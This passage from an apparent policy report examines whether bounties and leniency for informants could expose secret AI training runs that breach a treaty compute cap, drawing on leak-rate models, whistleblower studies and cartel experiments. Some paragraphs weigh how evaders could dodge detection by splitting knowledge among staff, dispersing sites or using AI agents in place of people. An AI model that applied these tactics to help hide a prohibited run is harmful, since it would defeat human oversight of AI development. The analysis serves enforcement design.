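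The formula's weak point is its assumption that insiders act independently. People on the same project see the same warning signs, read the same news and share managers, who may treat them well or badly. If half of all projects have loyal staff and an r of 0.1 per cent, and the other half are troubled and have an r of 1.9 per cent, the average is still 1 per cent. But a project with 500 insiders then has about a 30 per cent chance of keeping its secret, compared with 0.7 per cent under the simple formula. Nearly all the projects that keep their secret are those with loyal staff. A coalition that could choose committed staff would do better still.

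Insiders can also prompt one another to report. If only the first informant is paid, an employee who suspects that a colleague is about to report has a reason to hurry, just as a firm does. A single resignation or inspector's visit might then lead to several reports in a week. Shared loyalty would instead discourage reporting, so the formula could overstate or understate the risk. It is most useful for showing how quickly the risk grows with the number of people.

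### Estimating leak rates from exposed secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to measure the leak rate. The paper's aim was to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, by asking how long so many people could have kept quiet. Its formula for the probability of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), with φ = 1 − (1 − r)^N

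where N is the number of people involved, r is now each person's chance of causing a leak in a year, and φ is the expected number of leaks a year.

Grimes took three secrets that had come out and assumed each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The first was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic methods. The formula then gives a minimum value of r from the number of people and the years to exposure. The last column of the table applies that value to a two-year training run.

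| Secret | People counted | Years to exposure | Minimum leak rate per person a year | Chance that 500 insiders keep a two-year secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million | 99.6% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million | 99.6% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 79% |

Grimes concludes that conspiracies of a thousand or more people quickly become untenable. But even at the highest leak rate in the same figures, 500 insiders would have about a four-in-five chance of keeping a training run secret for two years. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5 per cent risk of exposure.

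The rates are low partly because Grimes chose figures that favour the conspirators. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, most of whom probably knew nothing about it. If only 300 knew, the rate would be a hundred times higher, and 500 insiders would have about a 69 per cent chance of keeping the secret for two years. The formula also overstates how well very large groups keep secrets, because φ can never exceed one leak a year. It gives a secret known to millions a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a year, though this flaw makes little difference for a few hundred people.

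Selection bias pushes the estimate the other way, because all three secrets came out, and a sample that excludes secrets still being kept tends to make leaks look more common than they are. Grimes concedes that this may bias the rates upwards, but replies that the other assumptions are cautious and that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came to light quickly. The Watergate example is a weak defence, since Watergate too is known only because it was exposed. With three cases and biases in both directions, the figures are not enough to establish whether r for a training run would be nearer one in a thousand or one in a million.

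The model also assumes that a single leak exposes the secret, but the FBI case suggests otherwise. Frederic Whitehurst eventually exposed that secret, but his superiors ignored the several hundred letters he wrote to them between 1992 and 1997. An authority that wants informants must also be able to act on what they report.

A later paper using the same model, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, describes leaks as "memoryless", meaning that the risk in the next month does not depend on how long the secret has held. That fits accidental leaks better than deliberate ones, because an insider's evidence would accumulate during a training run, and the bounty might grow with it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses a better guide to deliberate leaks, Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" when its members would lose little by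 betraying it and gain a large reward. On that view, r depends heavily on policy, and rates from three government scandals in which no bounty was offered are probably too low for a programme that pays hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Thirty people who did report

Beri and Baker studied 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. They usually spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each case in interviews, news reports and academic work. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Many of the results are ranges because the sources left some facts unclear.

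At least 90 per cent of the 30 whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and roughly four fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87 per cent appeared to act partly from moral motives, and at least a third bore a grudge. Money was one motive in 27 per cent of cases. That figure is a poor measure of how well a bounty would work, because only four whistleblowers used a legal channel that could have paid them. Money may have been the sole motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

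Employers or others retaliated against whistleblowers in 57 to 67 per cent of cases. Between 20 and 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent, though it helped those of 17 to 30 per cent. In at least 40 per cent of cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report. At least 47 per cent faced social pressure to stay quiet. That pressure could be strong in AI, which Beri and Baker describe as a relatively tight-knit industry.

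At least two thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. But in the 19 cases of continuing misconduct with a known end date, the misconduct lasted a median of three years. A training run might take two years, which means many could finish before similar reports had any effect.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, favours famous cases, and contains only reports that succeeded. They tried to compensate by noting what was known about colleagues who stayed silent, but the sample still cannot be used to estimate the share of insiders who report. It is therefore better evidence about what informants fear than about the value of r. As they say, the finding that only 13 per cent sought anonymity is especially doubtful, because an anonymous informant is less likely to become famous.

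The moral motives may not apply to AI either. Most of the whistleblowers were not complicit in the wrongdoing, whereas an engineer on a secret training run would usually be a participant. Fraud and safety violations, the most common offences in the sample, are also widely seen as wrong. Some engineers might see an illegal training run as a grave danger to the public, but others might think the cap is a mistake.

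### How many people would have to know?

Rahman argues that informants are a particular threat to dispersed training. Staff would have to buy, install and maintain equipment at every site, and any of them could report the training. A small team could in principle train a model in one secure building instead, but a large data centre is easier to see from outside.

The strength of that argument depends on the size of the run. Rahman's cheapest configurations use two sites for 10²⁴ FLOP, 34 for 10²⁵ and about 4,700 for 10²⁶. Rahman does not estimate staff numbers, but two informed people at each site would mean 4, 68 and about 9,400 insiders, before counting a central team. If each insider had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of keeping the secret would be 96 per cent for the smallest run, about 50 per cent for the second and almost zero for the largest. Employees are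 therefore a serious weakness for a large dispersed run but a minor one for a run that barely exceeds the draft treaty's cap.

Rahman estimates that if regulators counted a cluster's memory as well as its speed, an evader would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. With the same staffing per site, 34 sites and 68 insiders would become 170 sites and 340 insiders. If each insider had a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of keeping the secret would fall from 50 to 3 per cent. The extra staff might therefore deter evaders more than the extra cost of hardware.

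However, not everyone who works on a project understands it. A contractor who installs servers in one building may not know that the servers are for a training run, and Grimes notes that only people with adequate knowledge of a deception count towards N. If only ten of the 68 people knew the purpose of the run and the others could reveal nothing useful, the chance of secrecy would rise from 50 to 90 per cent. Dividing up knowledge this way would also reduce the hush payments.

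In the best case for the firms, each worker knows about only one site, but even that partial knowledge is useful to the authority. A technician can give the address of a building full of AI chips, and Rahman thinks inspecting a single site could expose the wider operation. MIRI points out, though, that one small site may look lawful by itself. The authority could pay modest sums for leads and reserve the full bounty for evidence that connects the sites. Restricting what workers know would also make the firms less efficient, since engineers who do not know about the other sites cannot easily fix faults that involve them.

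Automation could shrink the group further. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can increasingly write and test the software that a training run needs, and a bounty would not motivate them to report it. If agents replaced 30 people in a team of 70, the chance of keeping the secret at a 1 per cent leak rate would rise from 49 to 67 per cent, and the cost of matching a $300 million bounty would fall from $21 billion to $12 billion. Most of the people replaced would be on the central engineering team, because agents cannot deliver servers or replace failed power supplies. Automation would therefore help a run at one or two sites much more than a run at thousands. However, the agents' logs could also give the remaining insiders better evidence.

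### False accusations

Large bounties might tempt people to invent violations. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2021), in *Whistleblower rewards, false reports, and corporate fraud*, conclude that an authority can control the problem if it balances rewards against penalties for lying and the standard of proof in court. In the 2017 working paper, Buccirossi and colleagues derive the balance from a simple model. An employee receives R if the court convicts the firm and pays a penalty, f, if it does not. Let g be the chance that the court clears a guilty firm and i the chance that it convicts an innocent one. Honest employees report and dishonest ones stay quiet if

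i/(1 − i) < f/R < (1 − g)/g

If the court convicts 5 per cent of innocent firms and clears 20 per cent of guilty ones, the penalty must be between about 5 per cent of the reward and four times the reward. For a reward of $300 million, the minimum is about $16 million. Few employees could pay that, so Buccirossi and colleagues would add criminal penalties for fabricating evidence.

The standard of proof can upset this balance. If the standard is too strict, honest employees stay quiet because they will probably lose and pay the penalty. If it is too lax, dishonest employees report as well, and a firm gains less by obeying the law because it may be convicted anyway. Buccirossi and colleagues therefore consider rewards unsuitable for countries with unreliable courts. Retaliation also raises the minimum reward. If retaliation costs an informant $50 million and the penalty for a failed report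 is $16 million, an honest employee in the example needs at least $67 million.

Aubert and colleagues similarly find, for firms, that a fine for unfounded reports can separate true claims from false ones as long as the authority's two error rates add up to less than 100 per cent. Even a fairly unreliable authority would meet that condition, but the reward it could safely offer might be too small to break a cartel.

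False claims about a secret site should be easier to disprove than false claims about price-fixing, because inspectors can check whether the chips are there. Disputes over whether a known, approved run went slightly above its limit would be harder to settle. According to a VoxEU column presenting the model, false reports have not been a major problem in the United States. Beri and Baker add that the number of false tips matters less than how many of them succeed. American securities regulators received almost 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid only 47 people.

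Requiring staff to complain to their employer first might filter out weak claims, but Buccirossi and colleagues find that senior managers involved in the offence can use an internal reporting channel to identify the informant and buy that person's silence. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report internally. In a secret training run, an internal first report would give the firms a chance to make an offer before the authority heard anything.

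### Evidence kept for later

Bounties also give employees a reason to collect and keep evidence. Aubert and colleagues describe how an employee could use it to demand higher pay. If the firm does not trust the employee, it delays part of the hush payment until the job ends, and if the employee does not trust the firm, the employee keeps the evidence until that payment arrives. This helps the authority, because a raid is more likely to find documents that someone has kept.

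A bounty that grows with the run would tempt an insider to wait, as it would a firm. Competition between insiders limits the delay. With 41 insiders, each with a 1 per cent chance of reporting in a given quarter, there is a 67 per cent chance that none of the other 40 reports first. Waiting a quarter therefore pays only if the bounty grows by about half. With five insiders, growth of just over 4 per cent is enough. Delay is therefore a bigger problem in small, tightly controlled projects, where the authority has the fewest potential informants. A bounty that shrank after an insider first learned of the run would discourage waiting, but the authority would have to prove when the insider learned of it.

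### Money and conscience

Most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had moral motives, so a reward might do harm if it made reporting seem mercenary. Beri and Baker cite a review by Wallmeier (2023), which found that experiments give mixed results on whether money displaces moral motives, but that rewards make people more likely to report. They also describe a study of American pharmaceutical whistleblowers whose lawsuits could entitle them to 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered. The motives they cited most were integrity, justice and altruism. People may flatter themselves when they explain their motives, but the chance of a large payment had not kept these whistleblowers from reporting.

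An informant can also refuse the money. Buccirossi and colleagues mention a Deutsche Bank whistleblower who turned down a large award to protest the US regulator's failure to act against the bank.

Crowding out would make a bounty counterproductive only if the bounty deterred more people from reporting than it attracted. Suppose conscience alone gives each insider a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting, and the bounty halves that chance. The bounty would still increase reporting if the money persuaded more than one in 400 insiders to report when they would otherwise have stayed silent. A bounty of hundreds of millions of dollars would probably do that, but a small one might not, and it could still offend people who would have reported for nothing.

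## What happened when experimenters paid informants?

Partners in a secret run stay silent only if they trust one another, and we cannot calculate how much they would. Records of real cartels are also incomplete, because they omit an unknown number of cartels that stay hidden. Economists have therefore recruited volunteers, usually students, to play firms in a laboratory and keep the money their firms make. The experimenter sees every secret agreement and assigns the rules at random, so differences in behaviour between groups should come from the rules.

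### Pairs of firms under four sets of rules

In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) describe an experiment with 390 people in Stockholm and Rome. Each participant played one of two firms selling similar products and chose a price from 0 to 12 in every period. If both charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points. If both charged 9, each earned 180, which maximised their combined earnings. But a firm that cut its price to 7 while its partner stayed at 9 earned 296 and left the partner with 20. After each period, the pairs had an 85 per cent chance of staying together. Otherwise, everyone got a new anonymous partner.

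Two firms formed a cartel if both agreed to communicate before setting prices. They then had 30 seconds to exchange minimum acceptable prices, but the result was not binding. In one version of the game, cartels were legal. In the other three, an authority had a 10 per cent chance each period of finding a cartel and fining both members 200 points. Either member could also report the cartel, secretly before seeing its partner's price or openly after seeing it.

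The three versions differed in what happened to an informant. Under plain fines, it paid the full 200 points. Under leniency, a lone informant paid nothing, and under the reward rules it also collected its partner's fine. If both firms reported under either of these last two rules, each paid half the fine.

| | Cartels legal | Fines | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per period that an unattached pair formed a cartel | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
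| Cartels that a member reported, per period | n/a | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Members that undercut the agreed price | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |
| Average price in cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Average price overall | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Fines more than halved the rate at which pairs formed cartels, and leniency cut it by a further two fifths. But average prices rose under fines and barely changed under leniency, compared with the version in which cartels were legal. This was because the remaining cartels charged more and their members cheated less.

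### Why the surviving cartels were stronger

This is partly because enforcement discouraged the weakest cartels. Where cartels were legal, 27 per cent of participants charged 4 or less in the first period of a new agreement, compared with about 16 per cent under fines or leniency. These participants had presumably agreed on a high price only to undercut it. But Bigoni and colleagues found that high prices also became more common among the rest, which the loss of weak cartels cannot explain.

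Under plain fines, participants used the authority to punish partners who cheated. When only the partner had undercut the agreed price, 29 per cent of firms reported the cartel openly, although they lost 200 points by doing so. In an extra version without reporting, the average cartel price in Rome fell from 5.0 to 3.6. In another, participants met a new partner every period and so could gain nothing later by punishing anyone. Even then, 32 per cent of those cheated reported at a loss, so some people evidently inform out of anger.

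Leniency worked differently, because 70 per cent of those who undercut a partner also secretly reported the cartel, which left the partner nothing to report. The collapse of trust afterwards was the deterrent to undercutting. Under plain fines, pairs immediately re-formed close to 40 per cent of convicted cartels, but after a betrayal under leniency they almost never did. Firms that undercut their partner after at least one period of successful collusion later earned about 119 points a period under leniency, compared with 160 under fines. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that participants foresaw this, so those who had got past the first period had a strong reason to stay loyal.

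This side effect should be weaker in a single training run, since the partners have little future cooperation to lose.

### Why the reward broke almost every cartel

Under the reward rules, pairs formed 120 cartels. In 118 of them, a member reported the cartel in the first period. One more lasted until the next period, and only one pair colluded for the remaining seven periods of its match. Bigoni and colleagues describe the resulting prices as competitive. That is a slight overstatement, since the average was 4.0 and the competitive price is 3, but even pairs without a cartel charged about 3.5 when cartels were legal.

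More people tried to form cartels under the reward rules than under leniency, and many apparently did so to trick a partner and collect the fine. But unattached pairs were less likely to form cartels that kept prices high for at least one period, doing so 1.7 per cent of the time under the reward rules and 5.3 per cent under leniency. Such tricks would be a nuisance for a compute authority but not a disaster, because a firm that joins a run only to report it has a strong reason to report it early.

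Yet the reward was too small to make betraying a loyal partner more profitable than colluding. Under the published payoffs, each firm in a pair that kept to a price of 9 could expect about 1,115 points over the match, after fines. A firm that undercut its partner, reported it and collected the reward could expect about 1,063. By the basic condition for a stable coalition, these cartels should have lasted.

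The trust threshold explains the result better. If a disloyal firm cuts its price to 7 and reports whenever that helps it, a participant needed to be only 31 per cent sure of its partner to keep to the agreed price when cartels were legal or under plain fines, but 50 per cent sure under leniency and 83 per cent sure under the reward rules. These thresholds are calculated from the published payoffs, not reported in the paper. When members first formed a cartel under leniency, 56 per cent kept to the agreed price, just above the threshold. Only 28 per cent did so under the reward rules. A reward worth less than loyalty can therefore still break up a coalition if the partners doubt one another.

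### A high fine with no inspectors

*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2011) used the same game to test whether fear of a partner could replace fear of the authority as a deterrent. The experimenters varied the fine and the chance of outside detection in sessions with 256 students in Rome. They measured deterrence by how often participants who were not in a cartel tried to start one.

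The rates in the next table are calculated from the differences Bigoni and colleagues report between treatments. The trust thresholds are again calculated from the payoffs in their experiment.

| Rules | Fine in points | Detection per period | Attempts to form a cartel | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartels legal | none | none | just under 78% | 31% |
| Fines | 200 | 10% | 59% | 31% |
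| Fines | 1,000 | 2% | 38% | 31% |
| Fines | 1,000 | 0% | 54% | 31% |
| Leniency | 200 | 10% | 34% | 50% |
| Leniency | 1,000 | 2% | 25% | 75% |
| Leniency | 1,000 | 0% | 28% | 66% |

With leniency and a fine of 1,000 points, attempts to collude fell by almost 50 percentage points, even though the authority could never find a cartel by itself. Bigoni and colleagues attribute this mainly to distrust, since a firm that stayed silent could be fined only if its partner reported the cartel. That distrust was justified, as all 20 firms that undercut their partner in that treatment also reported the cartel.

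Two of the leniency treatments had the same expected fine from outside detection, 20 points a period. Attempts to collude were 9 percentage points lower with a fine of 1,000 and a 2 per cent chance of detection than with a fine of 200 and a 10 per cent chance. Within the leniency treatments, attempts fall as the trust threshold rises, which is consistent with distrust deterring collusion. Under plain fines the threshold never changes, so distrust cannot explain the differences between those treatments.

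Inspections still had some value. Raising the chance of detection from zero to 2 per cent cut attempts to form a cartel by 16 percentage points under plain fines, but by a statistically insignificant 3 points under leniency. However, a cartel needed both firms to agree, and the rate at which pairs under leniency formed one fell significantly, from 9.1 to 4.0 per cent.

Distrust probably did not cause the whole 50-point fall. Attempts still fell by about 24 points under plain fines with no outside detection, where a firm could be fined only if a member reported the cartel and paid the fine too. Bigoni and colleagues suspect that people reacted to instructions calling cartels illegal, which the instructions for the legal version did not do. The 26-point gap between the two treatments with a fine of 1,000 and no detection is the more reliable estimate of what leniency added. Each treatment had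 a single session of 32 people who could all meet one another, so the significance tests depend heavily on the model used to separate their decisions.

Accepting reports without granting immunity may encourage collusion. With a fine of 200 and no leniency, attempts to collude fell from 59 to 32 per cent when the option to report was removed, apparently because reporting had given cartel members a way to punish cheats. Similarly, a cheated partner's threat to go to the authority could help hold a training coalition together.

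### Groups of three and a less successful bonus

An earlier experiment found much less benefit from rewards. Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2003), in *Blowing the Whistle*, had 156 people in Bonn act as firms in groups of three that played only once. Each firm chose a price from 91 to 100, and those with the lowest price shared a profit equal to that price minus 90. If all three agreed, they could chat by computer for ten minutes before setting prices, about anything except their identities. Any member could report the cartel after seeing the prices. The authority had no other way to discover it, and the fine was 10 per cent of each firm's revenue.

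In the bonus version, informants escaped part or all of their own fine and split the money from fines paid by members that stayed silent. In theory, nobody should have formed a cartel under this rule.

| | Fines | Leniency | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that formed a cartel | 67% | 50% | 75% |
| Cartels that a member reported | 50% | 71% | 78% |
| Average market price | 96.6 | 93.7 | 95.7 |
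| Reported cartels among those where nobody undercut | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

Cartel formation and reporting did not differ significantly between the bonus and the other versions. The average price was slightly lower under the bonus than under plain fines, but not significantly so. Apesteguia and colleagues conjecture that some participants joined cartels hoping to outwit the others and collect the bonus, as many later did in Bigoni and colleagues' game.

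The two experiments' results differ less on exposure than on prices. An authority enforcing a compute limit cares whether a coalition survives. Two of the twelve groups ended with an unreported cartel under the bonus, compared with four of twelve under plain fines and two of fifteen under leniency, so the bonus had no visible benefit beyond that of immunity.

Practice may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Under the reward rules in Bigoni and colleagues' first experiment, about 80 per cent of price-cutters also reported secretly in the first five periods, and all of them did in the last five. Participants in Bonn had no chance to learn through practice. Members of a first training coalition would not either, although they would have lawyers to explain the incentives.

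The last row of the table is especially relevant to a training run, which has no agreed price to undercut, so the only way to betray the others is to report them. In four bonus groups, all three members kept the price at 100, and in two of those groups nobody reported. Each of these six people could have raised their profit from the game from about €7 to €20 by being the only one to report, and reporting would have paid more whatever the others did. Four groups are far too few for a reliable rate, but the result shows that people may stay loyal to strangers after ten minutes of conversation, even when betrayal would nearly triple their profit.

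### Disagreements over leniency

In *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) tested fines and leniency, but not rewards, on 52 groups of three that stayed together for at least 20 periods. With a 15 per cent chance of detection, fines without leniency reduced the share of periods with a cartel from 47 to 27 per cent, and fines with leniency reduced it to 13 per cent.

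Individuals were about as willing to talk under leniency as under plain fines, but under leniency, groups more often had two members who wanted to talk and a third who refused. So if a coalition needs every firm to join, one cautious firm can prevent it.

Unlike Bigoni and colleagues, Hinloopen and Soetevent found that leniency also weakened the cartels that survived. Hinloopen and Soetevent's participants could report only after learning the lowest price in the group, and they never changed partners. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that people who kept the same partners could not recover from an early betrayal, while their own participants learned from failed matches and tried loyalty in later ones.

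*From overt to tacit collusion* (Hinloopen and Soetevent, 2008) presents experimental evidence that leniency can have adverse effects, with firms moving from open agreements to unspoken ones. Partners in a training run cannot do the same, because they have to communicate to connect their computers.

*Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust* (Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent, 2023), a review of this research, concludes that leniency generally reduces cartel formation and exposes more cartels, but may make the surviving cartels more resilient. The review also supports the emphasis on large fines. In an experiment by Chowdhury and Wandschneider (2018), leniency worked better with a high fine and a low chance of detection than with a low fine and a high chance of detection.

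According to Hinloopen and colleagues, two 2021 experiments, one by Dijkstra and colleagues and one by Andres and colleagues, found leniency less effective when participants could write what they liked instead of only exchanging prices. This is bad news for a compute authority, since companies planning a joint run would talk for months. It also weakens a reassuring result from the reward experiment, in which no pair took turns reporting and collecting the fine. Those participants could send only prices, so they had no way to propose such a plan.

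Later experiments tested denying leniency to ringleaders, as an authority might want to do with the firm that organised the run. When Bigoni and colleagues tried this with pairs, it deterred no more cartels and prices rose, though the rule left only one firm in each pair that could report with immunity. The review adds that in Clemens and Rau's (2019) experiment, which used groups of four, excluding ringleaders encouraged firms to become ringleaders. One possible reason is that a firm that cannot obtain immunity is a more trustworthy partner.

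Experimenters have also tested whether private lawsuits discourage informants. Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues begin with Lufthansa, which received full immunity for exposing an air-cargo cartel and then faced a €1.76 billion claim from Deutsche Bahn. According to the review, private damages claims in their experiments discouraged cartels from forming but stabilised those that did form. The stabilising effect disappeared when the informant was protected from such claims.

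### From price-fixing to a training run

The evidence on rewards comes from only 48 participants who played under Bigoni and colleagues' reward rules and 36 who played under the Bonn bonus. Most were students, although Hinloopen and colleagues say that experiments with professionals often, but not always, give similar results.

The sums were small as well. At 200 points to the euro, Bigoni and colleagues' reward was worth €1 and their highest fine €5. The ratio of reward to gain matters more for the comparison. A participant could expect about 533 points of extra profit from full collusion, before fines, so the reward was worth about 38 per cent of a member's share. In the three-firm training example, a reward equal to all the partners' fines is worth 50 per cent of a share, and a reward equal to 30 per cent of them is worth 15 per cent. If the same firms were competing for a $1 trillion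 prize, even the larger reward would be worth only 0.6 per cent of a share, a ratio that neither reward experiment comes near.

Anonymous partners also had less reason to stay loyal than companies that know one another. They could not pay a deposit, retaliate in another market or damage an informant's reputation. But they faced no prison sentences or loss of their business, and they knew the exact chance of detection, which firms would have to guess.

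Price-fixing also tempts firms to cheat in a way that a single large project does not. In *Ordered Leniency*, Landeo and Spier studied a situation closer to such a project. Groups committed short-term harmful acts, and early informants received lower penalties. They also found a race to report, but they did not test payments.

Group size is the hardest gap to fill, because both reward experiments used a single size. In new cartels under leniency, members had a 56 per cent chance of keeping to the agreement. If each member independently had that chance, 31 per cent of pairs would hold, but only about 10 per cent of groups of four. Real members would adjust to the size of the group, and might become more or less loyal as it grew. Bigoni and colleagues chose pairs partly because people in larger groups may hesitate to punish a cheat when the punishment also hurts an innocent member. The same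 reluctance could keep some informants silent, though it would probably restrain a company less than it would a student.

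## What do real cartels and informant programmes show?

Executives in real cartels have kept their secrets for years at the risk of heavy fines and sometimes prison, while students in laboratory experiments keep theirs for a few minutes with a few euros at stake. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) uses the records of 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990 to estimate what made a cartel more or less likely to end.

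### How long secret groups last

The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. Just under a tenth ended within two years, and a third of those that lasted more than five years also lasted more than ten. Levenstein and Suslow list other studies of international cartels, going back to the late nineteenth century, with averages between 5.3 and 8.3 years. A review, *What determines cartel success?*, puts the average at about five years but finds that durations cluster around two values, so the average describes many cartels poorly.

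More than 90 per cent of the cartels therefore lasted longer than the two years that Rahman allows for a dispersed training run.

The sample leaves out every cartel that escaped the authorities. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that it misses many that fell apart too quickly to attract attention, which would make their average duration too high. Their start dates may make it too low, because they had to count each cartel's life from the first agreement that investigators could document, and some cartels had probably begun earlier.

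Price-fixing is also easier to sustain than a shared training run, because it can be profitable from the start and a handful of executives at each firm can manage it. All 81 cartels held face-to-face meetings, but those involve far fewer people than a dispersed run would. How long the cartels lasted is therefore good evidence that rival companies can trust one another for years, but weaker evidence that a large workforce would stay silent.

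### Large cartels did not break up sooner

The average cartel had 7.4 members, and sizes ranged from two to 35, the largest being in shipping. In the worked example, by contrast, a coalition of seven would break up if an informant received 30 per cent of its partners' fines.

Levenstein and Suslow found that the number of members had no significant effect on a cartel's chance of ending in a given year if it had survived until then, though they too had expected larger cartels to be less stable. This held both for collapse from within and for discovery by the authorities. Selten's dividing line of five firms made no significant difference either. They report that every earlier study that made this kind of comparison also found that size did not affect the chance of a breakup. Levenstein and Suslow counted a member's voluntary confession as collapse from within, so their result covers the decision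 to report.

This does challenge the idea that small coalitions are safer, but it provides little evidence about rewards, because the leniency programmes in the study offered confessing firms only immunity or a lower fine, not payment. When firms are offered only immunity, size also matters little under the basic condition, since the coalition in the example would hold until it had more than 100 members.

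The trust thresholds are harder to reconcile with the result. They rise with group size even under immunity alone, from 9 per cent for two firms to 77 per cent for seven. Perhaps firms form large cartels only when they have unusually good reasons to trust one another, so the most fragile large groups never appear in the records. Many of the large cartels relied on a trade association, which gave members a place to communicate and settle disputes. Partners in a first secret training run would have to build that trust without an established institution.

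Cartels that used a trade association were less likely to collapse, but authorities were more likely to break them up, probably because the association made them more visible and left a longer written record. A contractor that coordinated a training run for several firms would create a similar trade-off.

### What ended them

Almost 80 per cent of the cartels ended when an authority intervened. The average life of a cartel depended on how it ended.

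| How the cartel ended | Average life in years |
|---|---|
| A member applied for amnesty | 10.3 |
| A firm already caught in one cartel gave evidence about another | 8.8 |
| An authority investigated for other reasons | 8.2 |
| Members cheated on the agreement | 7.7 |
| Outside producers grew too strong | 6.4 |

Twenty-nine of the cartels ended through investigations that did not start with an amnesty application, an earlier case or a customer's complaint, which made this the most common cause. Another 13 ended through firms already in trouble over a different cartel. Amnesty applications and customer complaints together account for the rest of the authorities' cases, about 22. Voluntary confessions by firms that no authority was yet pursuing therefore ended at most roughly a quarter of the cartels.

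Cheating ended only six of the cartels, although members of many others cheated at some point. A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members whose sales fell short, typically by having firms that had sold more than their quota buy goods from those that had sold less. These cartels were significantly less likely to collapse. The 19 per cent that actually punished members were significantly more likely to collapse, which Levenstein and Suslow attribute to deeper disagreements about the terms of the deal. Similarly, a training coalition might do better to agree in advance on what happens if one partner's chips fail than to rely on threats.

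Cartels were also more likely to break up if a member earned too little to cover its interest payments. The general interest rate had no significant effect in this sample, but Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, which studied more than 500 American cartels that the Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found more breakups when real interest rates were high. The findings on members' finances and on high real rates both fit the theory of repeated games, in which firms that discount the future heavily are less likely to keep cooperating. In a training coalition, the most likely informant might be a developer that is running out of cash while the model is still a year from completion.

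### Reporting the cartel that no longer pays

A firm that belongs to several cartels can choose which ones to report. Rhône-Poulenc, a French chemical company, faced charges over a vitamins cartel and gave evidence about another in methionine, a feed additive. In return it received amnesty for methionine and a reduced penalty for vitamins. It did not mention a third cartel, in methylglucamine.

Levenstein and Suslow attribute the difference to profit. The methionine cartel no longer had much effect on prices, and Monsanto, a large producer, had refused to join it. The methylglucamine cartel had only two members, who controlled the entire world market. Shell similarly reported a wax cartel in March 2005, a month after the members had met in Hamburg and failed to agree on prices.

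These cases support the earlier prediction that an authority relying on informants would hear mainly about disappointing training runs. But they are only a few examples, and the end of the methylglucamine cartel is evidence against it. The other member, Merck KGaA, obtained leniency and Rhône-Poulenc paid a fine, so even two firms with a whole market to themselves could not count on each other's silence once the authorities were offering immunity.

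### The yearly chance of being caught

The calculations for three firms used an assumed 10 per cent chance that the authority would find the run without an informant's help. Records of real cartels give some idea of whether that figure is reasonable.

The best-known estimate of a cartel's chance of indictment comes from Bryant and Eckard (1991). *Price Fixing* inferred it from how long prosecuted American cartels had lasted. If a fixed fraction of cartels ends each year, a higher fraction means shorter lives. The paper put the chance at no more than 13 to 17 per cent a year. Harrington and Wei's *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* reports that later studies using similar methods found about 13 per cent for cartels convicted by the European Commission and 24 per cent for cartels in more than 20 developing countries.

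The words "at most" are important, because a cartel can also collapse without anyone catching it. Let d be the chance that the authority discovers a cartel in a given year, and k the chance that the cartel collapses by itself. The chance that it ends that year is then

1 − (1 − k)(1 − d)

Cartel durations reveal only this combined figure. Suppose it is 15 per cent. If cartels never collapse by themselves, d is also 15 per cent and the authority eventually finds every cartel. If k is 10 per cent, d is about 5.6 per cent and about 63 per cent of cartels escape detection, assuming that a cartel that has just collapsed is as easy to discover as an active one. Harrington and Wei conclude that durations alone cannot show how many cartels go undetected.

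Many researchers have overlooked this, including Harrington in an earlier paper. Hinloopen and Soetevent also relied on the literature when they set the 15 per cent chance of detection in their laboratory experiment.

Harrington and Wei also asked whether discovered cartels are typical of all cartels. They would be if every cartel had the same chances of collapse and discovery, because discovery would then work like a random draw. Real cartels differ in these chances, which biases estimates of how long cartels last in two opposite directions. Unstable cartels often collapse before anyone finds them, so the discovered ones seem too durable. Conspicuous cartels have the opposite effect because they are caught early and often.

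To estimate the net error, Harrington and Wei used 224 American cartels that began between 1960 and 1985, mostly before the modern leniency programme. The discovered cartels lasted 5.8 years on average. The true average for all cartels probably lay between about 5.3 and 6.8 years, and a cartel had roughly a 17 per cent chance each year of collapsing, being discovered or both. These figures depend on the statistical distribution Harrington and Wei assumed for k and d, but they suggest that hidden cartels did not last much longer or shorter than known ones.

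### Estimating what nobody found

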